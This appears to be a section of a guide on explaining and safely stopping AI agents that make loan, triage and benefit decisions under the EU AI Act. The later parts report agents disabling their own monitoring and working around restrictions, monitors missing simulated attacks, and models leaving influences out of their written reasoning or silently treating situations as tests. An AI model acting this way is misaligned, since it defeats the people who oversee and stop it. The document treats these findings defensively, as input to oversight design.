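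In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared explanations for a simple program and an agent. The program sorted job advertisements into IT and other jobs. A standard method of ranking each word's influence gave similar rankings when the text changed slightly (a correlation of 0.86). They then gave an agent 50 airline customer-service tasks and condensed each run into six pass-or-fail checks. The ranking method could show which kinds of mistake were generally associated with failure, but not what had gone wrong in a particular run. The logs were more useful, showing that the agent had lost track of the facts of the case in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages are rough, because the sample is small and a language model did the labelling.

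### A trace linked to evidence

The trace that a provider needs for its logging duties can also serve to explain an agent's decision. The explanation is a short account, drawn from the full log and the original documents, that gives the source of every fact.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that produces such an account. The software splits the agent's goal into separate requirements, such as "establish the monthly income". At each step, it records whether the agent acted as if the requirement was settled and whether the trace contains evidence for it. It keeps the agent's notes separate from what the tools returned. A language model proposes the entries in this record, and fixed rules reject any that lack a pointer to the trace. The software then writes a short narrative from the result. Human raters found these narratives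 more faithful and complete than those of a model simply told to explain the trace.

The method does not check whether the agent's answer is right. It also treats a requirement as properly settled when the only support is the agent's own notes, which is too generous for a loan. A bank should require outside evidence of income. A trace can prove that the agent opened a bank statement, but no software can make it show how much the statement influenced the model.

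### Letting a scorecard decide

The bank can avoid that last problem by giving the agent less to decide. The agent gathers a few defined facts, and a fixed scorecard turns them into a decision that anyone can recalculate. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a related research approach in which a language model translates a question into a small program, and the program works out the answer. The program's steps are the ones that produced the answer, but this works only for questions that can be expressed as a program.

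The scorecard below is invented. It approves a loan at 70 points or more.

| Factor | Scale | What the agent found | Points | Average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Under €1,200: 0; from €1,200: 15; from €1,600: 30; from €2,200: 40 | €1,090 | 0 | 25 |
| Missed payments in two years | Two or more: 0; one: 15; none: 30 | One | 15 | 25 |
| Time in current job | Under one year: 0; from one year: 10; from five years: 20 | Three years | 10 | 12 |
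| Other loan instalments | Over €200 a month: 0; up to €200: 10; none: 20 | None | 20 | 10 |
| Total | | | 45 | 72 |

The applicant is 25 points short. Compared with the maximum score, the applicant lost 40 points on income, 15 on the missed payment and 10 on time in the job. The bank can therefore give low income as the main reason and the missed payment as the second.

A scorecard explains only what happens after the agent enters the facts. If it had a yes-or-no field for "stable employment", the agent would be making a judgement about the applicant and recording it as a fact, which would hide the real decision again. Fields such as "start date of current contract" leave much less room for this. The lending agent is still high-risk under this design.

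### The smallest change that would alter the result

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have had to be different. It takes the case and the decision rule as inputs and searches for the nearest case with a better result:

x* = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve

Here x is the applicant's case, x′ is a changed version of it, f is the decision rule and d measures the size of the change.

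On the scorecard, an income of €1,600 would add 30 points and bring the total to 75. No other single change is enough, because the applicant would have 60 points without the missed payment and 55 with five years in the job. Those two changes together would give exactly 70. The applicant therefore needs either €510 more a month, or a clean record and two more years in the same job. Which of these is "smallest" depends on how the bank defines d. If d counts the facts that change, the higher income is the smallest change. If d measures how hard a change is to make, waiting may be easier than getting a 47% pay rise, so the bank should give the applicant both options.

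Counterfactuals are harder to find for an agent that makes the whole decision itself, because the same file may lead to different results on different days. The bank would have to look for a change that makes approval likely enough, such as in at least 95% of runs, and estimate that probability by running the changed case many times. The documents in the changed case must also agree with each other. If the bank raises the income on the payslip but not on the bank statement, the agent may flag the file as a possible forgery and refuse the application for that new reason.

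### Dividing the result among the factors

Feature attribution gives each factor a share of the result. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out factor i, and n is the number of factors. In the loan example, v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have average values. The formula gives a weighted average of how much the score changes when factor i is added to each set.

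Since the scorecard simply adds points, each Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the average:

- Income: 0 − 25 = −25
- Missed payments: 15 − 25 = −10
- Time in current job: 10 − 12 = −2
- Other loans: 20 − 10 = +10

These add up to −27, the difference between the applicant's 45 points and the average of 72. Time in the job accounts for a loss of 10 points when the applicant is compared with the maximum, but only 2 when compared with the average. Both figures are correct, so the bank has to say which comparison it is using.

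Four factors have 16 subsets, which a computer can check instantly. An agent's 20 steps have 1,048,576, so at 30 runs per subset the bank would need more than 31 million runs. Approximations can reduce that number, but they cannot solve the bigger problem that steps depend on one another. If the agent had not fetched the credit record, it might have asked the applicant for another document, so it is unclear what the score would have been "without" that step.

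*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) adapts attribution to agents by ranking instructions, tool outputs and memories by how much each contributed to a given action. An investigator could use such a ranking to discover that a memory from another customer's case influenced a refusal. The ranking would be little help to the applicant, who needs to know which fact to dispute.

### What the trace adds when the agent misreads a payslip

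The points, the counterfactual and the Shapley values all show income as the main reason, and all three are correct for someone who earns €1,090. But the applicant actually earns €1,900, which gives a score of 75, and should have received the loan.

The trace can show where the mistake happened. If the text-recognition tool returned "€1,900" and the agent then entered 1,090 in the scorecard, an automatic comparison can find the contradiction without anyone having to complain. But if the tool itself returned "€1,090", the rest of the trace is consistent and Vineis and colleagues' software would not flag anything. A person would have to look at the scan, or the agent would have to compare the payslip with the salary payments on the bank statement. The trace must therefore include the original image as well as the extracted text.

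Once the vendor knows which of the two happened, it also knows what to repair. A faulty text-recognition tool may have misread hundreds of other payslips, and the bank can search its traces for applications that went through the same tool.

### Whether a model's written reasoning is the real reason

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The bank could use this text as its explanation if it showed what led to the decision. Researchers have tested whether it does by adding a hint to a question, selecting the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

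The best-known results are from 2025. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. By keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgment, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. If a bank lets its agent write the refusal letter, the letter may therefore omit influences that appear in the agent's reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, because different ways of classifying the same answers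 gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider a question and find a sound argument, which it then reports accurately. This is a fair criticism of the tests as a measure of how models think, but it doesn't help an applicant much. If a note in the file that says "difficult customer" changed the decision, an explanation that omits it is incomplete, however sound the other reasons are.

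The most relevant results for agents come from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani et al., 2026), which tested 15 models. Each model received information about a user's preferences, such as political views, in identical wording either in the user's message or through a tool. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to have recorded its decision to do so if the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A lending agent gets nearly all its information from tools and raw documents. The figures may differ for loan decisions, which involve income rather than political preferences,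 but it would be unwise to assume that the problem disappears.

As models become more capable, their written reasoning may reveal less about how they reach decisions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests this from two imperfect indicators: how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how far they can control what that reasoning contains. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar concern at Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

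### Reading a model's internal activity

If the written reasoning is incomplete, researchers can try to read the model's internal state directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true or readable descriptions. The tool was still useful in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

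That success has not carried over to explaining particular decisions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked AI investigators to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Giving the investigators this tool or two others that read internal activity did not improve their predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

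Lindsey thinks the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Given the results of Karvonen and colleagues, a bank should not yet base a refusal letter on these techniques. A bank that rents its model from a supplier will also usually have no access to the model's internal activity.

### Testing an explanation by changing the stated reason

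A more practical test, which needs no access to a model's internals, is to change the factors described as decisive in its reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, sets out this test formally. Karvonen and colleagues have automated this kind of experiment. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The investigators suspected that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

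Suppose the bank has no scorecard and its agent writes that it refused a loan because the income was too low. The bank can test this in four steps:

1. Copy the case, fix the model version, and block real payments and letters.
2. Raise the income consistently in the payslip, the form and the bank statements.
3. Run the original and the changed case 30 times each.
4. Repeat the test with something the explanation did not mention, such as the applicant's name or postcode.

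If refusals fall from 29 of 30 to 2 of 30 when the income rises, the stated reason is well supported. If they only fall to 26, something else is probably driving the decision. If changing the applicant's name changes the result, the bank has a discrimination problem as well as a poor explanation. Thirty runs are enough to detect large effects but not small ones. Even if none of the 30 results changes, the true rate of change could be nearly 10%.

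A reason can fail the test and still be true. On the scorecard, removing the missed payment raises the score from 45 to 60, so the missed payment did lower the score, but the bank would still refuse the loan without it. When an explanation gives several reasons, the bank should change them together as well as one at a time.

Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments costs about $1 to $2. Loan files are longer than most of their prompts, so a bank would pay more, but it could afford to test every refusal an applicant disputes and a random sample of the rest.

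### Which method supports which duty

None of these methods meets every legal duty, and the written reasoning meets none of them by itself.

| Method | Duties it can support | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trace linked to evidence | Logging under Article 12; showing which personal data the agent used (GDPR Article 15) and what role it played (Article 86) | How the model weighed the evidence |
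| Scorecard | The main elements of the decision (Article 86); the procedure actually applied (GDPR); the logic of a credit assessment (Consumer Credit Directive) | Whether the facts are correct |
| Counterfactual | Explaining an automated decision (GDPR Article 15) by showing how different data would have changed it | Whether the rule is fair |
| Shapley values | Helping deployers interpret a score (Article 13); looking for sources of bias (Article 10) | What went wrong in one agent run |
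| Written reasoning | Giving reviewers ideas about what to check | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones |

To explain the refused car loan, the bank would need the scorecard for the reasons, the counterfactual to make them useful, and the trace to confirm that the income figure was correct before sending the letter.

### A simple rule or a more capable agent

The case against scorecards is that they ignore information. For example, a seasonal worker may earn €900 in January and €3,500 in July. An agent that reads a year of bank statements can identify that the worker can afford the loan, but a scorecard that uses the latest payslip cannot. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, a bank that chooses the scorecard because it is easier to explain is refusing loans to people who could repay them.

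The strength of this argument depends partly on how many mistakes people can get corrected. Suppose that out of 10,000 qualified applicants, a scorecard wrongly refuses 400 and an opaque agent wrongly refuses 300. If the scorecard's clear reasons help half of the 400 get their refusals reversed, 200 wrongful refusals remain. If only a tenth of the agent's 300 succeed because they can't tell what went wrong, 270 remain, so the scorecard does less harm. But many people never complain. If only a fifth of the 400 got their refusals reversed, 320 would remain, and the agent would be better. A bank can measure these rates. It should also count loans that customers can't repay, because nobody complains about an approval, so appeals don't reduce the more accurate system's advantage there.

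For consumer loans and most public benefits, a fixed rule seems the better starting point. The relevant facts are few, the law often prescribes them, and a wrong refusal does serious harm that the applicant can help correct. The capable agent can still help find and check the facts. The bank could add average income over twelve months to the scorecard and have the agent send cases that still don't fit to a loan officer.

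A fixed rule is much less suitable for medical diagnosis, because a scorecard with four factors would discard most of the information in a scan. Hiring falls in between, because a rule can check a lorry driver's licence but works poorly for assessing an unusual career. Where a provider needs the more capable system, it should test the system's stated reasons before release and again whenever the model changes.

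## Stopping an agent safely

If a bank discovers that its lending agent misreads payslips, it has to stop the agent before the agent refuses more people who qualify. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

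The Act does not define "safe state". A sensible reading is that the stopped system causes no further harm and people can handle its unfinished cases. A program that only displays a score may need little more than an off switch to reach that state, but an agent that pays out loans needs much more.

The standards may make this more precise. Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, which was open for comment until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses on reaction times, on situations where people cannot technically intervene in real time, and on the transition to a safe state. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), already advises in a non-binding guide that every high-risk system should have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, however much autonomy it has. The guide also recommends a business continuity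 plan, so that the work can resume, and says the provider's manuals should explain how to stop the system.

### When someone has to stop the agent

Under Article 26(5), a deployer may have to suspend the system before a risk is proven. Switching off one function may not be enough. If the bank blocks payouts but keeps sending the agent's refusals, it is still using the system that misreads payslips.

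In the European Commission's text of Article 26, the rule that lets banks meet their monitoring duty through financial law does not mention suspension. A bank should therefore assume that it must still suspend a dangerous agent.

The provider's duty starts earlier. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to consider that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers. This applies even if the breach puts nobody in danger, for example when the agent has stopped keeping logs. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authority.

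A vendor that hosts its agent can disable it for every customer with one command, so 40 hospitals using the same triage agent would all lose it at once. The words "as appropriate" give the vendor some room to make a quick correction instead when a shutdown would do more harm. Article 26(5) gives the deployer no such choice, so the deployer needs another way to do the agent's work. If a benefits office has reassigned all its case handlers, suspending the agent leaves claimants without decisions.

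### What remains after an agent halts

Switching off a scoring program is simple because the program changes nothing outside itself. Nannini and colleagues emphasise that an agent does make outside changes when it sends emails, carries out transactions and alters databases. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, notes that an agent halted mid-task can leave records open and other systems waiting for a message that will never come. For example, if the lending agent halts after entering a €12,000 loan in the bank's accounts but before sending the money, the customer appears to owe €12,000 that never arrived.

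Other agents may also keep working after one is stopped. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises guidance that treats a shutdown as the end of a single entity, because an agent may already have given tasks and access keys to other agents. Stopping the first agent does not withdraw those tasks or keys.

Some effects of an agent's decisions are permanent. An applicant wrongly refused a loan on Monday may have taken a more expensive one elsewhere by Wednesday. The bank can reverse its decision, but it cannot cancel the other contract.

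### A safe state for each process

| Process | What the agent must stop doing | What has to continue | Who suffers if the stop lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan | Approving, refusing and paying out | Staff receive applications and pay out loans the bank has already agreed | A buyer who loses the car to someone else |
| Hiring round | Ranking, rejecting and inviting | The employer accepts applications and holds the interviews already arranged | An applicant who has to answer another job offer by Friday |
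| Triage queue | Ordering patients | Nurses register and assess patients | A patient whose condition worsens unnoticed |
| Benefit payment | Deciding claims and ordering new payments | The office makes the regular payments it has already approved | A claimant who cannot pay the rent |

Simply freezing an agent can be dangerous. If a triage screen keeps displaying the last ranking, a new patient with a heart attack may appear at the bottom or not at all. When the agent stops, the system should remove the ranking, sound an alarm and show each patient's arrival time and the last category a nurse assigned. Nurses can then reassess everyone, starting with the patients nobody has seen.

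Medical devices raise the same problem. AESIA uses an insulin pump as an example and wants a doctor to confirm each dose the system proposes. But cutting off insulin completely can be life-threatening for someone with type 1 diabetes. If the system is stopped, it would be safer for the pump to return to a basic dose the doctor has already approved.

Stopping an agent also creates a backlog. The benefits office with 600 claims a day has five reviewers, who can decide 60 claims a day without the agent if each claim takes 30 minutes. During a three-day stop, 1,800 claims arrive and 1,620 are still waiting at the end. The office should decide in advance which claimants come first and whether it can pay advances to people without other income. These delays are a reason to prepare for a stop, not to keep a faulty agent running.

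### From the first limit to the handover

Much of the protection has to be in place before anything goes wrong. The provider can start from its inventory of the agent's external actions and mark those that nobody can fully undo, such as sending a payment or a rejection letter. Before each of these, the agent saves the state of the case and pauses, either until an employee approves the action or for a fixed period in which someone can cancel it. Pausing is suitable for actions that can wait, such as sending a refusal letter, but not for urgent ones such as dispatching an ambulance.

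Besides capping each payment, the payment system should limit the number per minute and the total per day. These limits have to apply to all agents together, because if each agent can make 12 payments a minute, a coordinating agent can double the number of payments by starting twice as many helpers. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes "circuit breakers" that automatically halt an agent when it exceeds a spending or rate limit.

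Simple, fixed limits are useful partly because monitoring software often misses suspicious behaviour, and a limit works even when no one recognises a payment as suspicious. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring, the software missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and detected only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

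Permissions that expire protect against an agent that never receives the order to stop. If each permission lasts five minutes and a separate system has to renew it, an agent making 12 payments a minute can send at most 60 more after the renewals end. Shorter permissions reduce that number but make the agents depend on the renewal system. If that system fails, a triage agent stops unexpectedly, so the hospital needs the same fallback as for a deliberate stop.

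An order to stop an agent has to reach every sub-agent. The provider can keep a register of which agent started which, and derive each sub-agent's permissions from those of the agent above it, so that cancelling a permission also cancels those derived from it. The order should also go directly to the payment system, the mail server and any outside company whose agents have received work. NHIMG, an industry site on software identities, warns that a stopped agent can leave another agent holding outdated permissions, and that a poor connection can delay their cancellation.

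For agents that other processes depend on, NHIMG recommends a partial stop in stages, which include narrowing the agent's tasks, cutting off sensitive tools, letting it read but not change data, and preserving its state for recovery. For example, a hospital could block an agent from changing the order of patients but still let it display their test results. This would be useful when one tool is faulty, but a deployer that must suspend the whole system cannot rely on it.

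The next step is to reverse the agent's completed actions, normally starting with the most recent. Software can restore a database entry, but a sent email needs a correction, and recovering a payment requires the recipient's cooperation or a legal claim. In a benefits office, the agent should not reclaim money automatically, because hasty recovery caused harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The software can correct the office's own records and let an official decide on repayment.

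Finally, staff need a list of open cases showing the last completed step in each, any action whose result is unknown, the next deadline and anything the agent has promised the applicant. Every payment should carry a unique number that the payment system accepts only once. Otherwise, an agent that restarts with an old record of the case could make the same payment twice.

### Enforcing the stop outside the model

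Like the payment limits, the stop mechanism should work even if the model does not follow instructions. A model may not read a stop message until its current tool call finishes. Taking away what the agent needs to act is more reliable. Axios describes a commercial example, "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The product then blocks the agent's credentials, so the agent cannot use them even if the model keeps running.

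Agents have at times worked around restrictions or weakened the systems that monitor them. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes an example that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. An agent should therefore not have permission to change its own limits, its logs or the stop mechanism. An employee who manages the agent through another agent should also be unable to pass on such permission by accident.

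In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a theory of "safely interruptible" agents. A system that learns from rewards might learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong defined conditions under which interruptions would not teach the system to avoid them. They proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, already met these conditions, and that another, Sarsa, could meet them with a small change. Their theory is about what a system learns from being stopped, so it does not help with a payment that has already left the bank or with sub-agents at another company.

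### Fifty agents and a 40-second delay

Suppose a benefits office uses 50 agents to pay out heating grants of €200, and each makes 12 payments a minute. After a faulty update, they start paying people who have already received the grant. An official orders a stop, which takes 40 seconds to reach all of them:

50 × 12 × 40 / 60 = 400 payments

The office has sent €80,000 after the order to stop. But the official will rarely notice the fault at once. If noticing it takes ten minutes, the agents send 6,000 payments before the order and 400 after it.

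The office could add a shared limit of 60 payments a minute. This still allows 28,800 payments in an eight-hour day, so an office that makes 24,000 a day would lose nothing by it. It could also hold every payment for 30 minutes before sending it, and cancel the waiting payments when the agents halt. If the agents work at a steady pace and every payment after the update is wrong, the number that reaches claimants is:

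N = r × max(0, d + h − w)

Here r is the number of payments per minute, d is the time until someone orders the stop, h is the delay in halting, and w is the holding period, all in minutes.

| Safeguard | Fault noticed at once | After 10 minutes | After 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 6,400 | 27,400 |
| Limit of 60 a minute | 40 | 640 | 2,740 |
| 30-minute hold | 0 | 0 | 9,400 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 940 |

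The rate limit reduces the damage by the same proportion however long the fault goes unnoticed. The holding period prevents all the damage if the office reacts in time, but much less if it does not. The two work well together because the office cannot know in advance how quickly someone will notice the fault.

Both safeguards have to run in the payment system and act before the money leaves. An instant transfer in euros reaches the recipient within ten seconds, so a hold that starts after the transfer is useless. The hold delays correct payments too, but half an hour matters little for a heating grant. When the office cancels the held payments, it must check whether any were due to people who had not yet been paid, and send those again.

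Who has the authority to stop the agents matters as much as the software. If the official who spots the fault has to find a director before stopping the agents, and this takes 15 minutes, the unrestricted agents send another 9,000 payments. The person on duty should be able to stop them without anyone else's approval. Restarting them is less urgent and can require a second person's approval.

### What a stop drill should measure

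Most of an agent's controls run every day, so people soon notice faults in them, but a stop mechanism is rarely used and can fail without anyone noticing. In another post, Kelly gives an example in which the command to cancel permissions returns an error after an update and nobody reads it. After another update, the stop may no longer find the sub-agents. Kelly's employer has a commercial interest in this argument, but it applies to any emergency equipment that people rarely use.

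The deployer should therefore practise the whole stop, including the work that staff take over, and measure:

- how long it takes from the first sign of a fault until someone with authority gives the order
- how long it takes from the order to the last action by any agent, and how many actions happen in between
- how many sub-agents and permissions remain active, according to the logs of the payment system and other tools
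- for how many open cases staff can tell exactly what the agent has and has not done
- how many completed steps the software reverses correctly
- how long the most urgent cases wait before a person deals with them
- whether the restart loses any cases or repeats any payments

The deployer should set a target for each measure before the drill. The benefits office might accept 40 payments after the stop order, which at 60 a minute means halting within 40 seconds. If halting takes 90 seconds in the drill, the office has to find the slow agent or lower the rate limit until it does.

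Most drills should use a copy of the system with fictitious cases and blocked payments. But the copy may differ from the live system in a setting that matters, so the deployer should also stop the live agent occasionally, at a quiet hour and with extra staff present. It should repeat the drill whenever the provider changes the model, the tools or the hosting. A hospital should hold some of its drills at night, when patients still need triage but the people who know the agent best are off duty.
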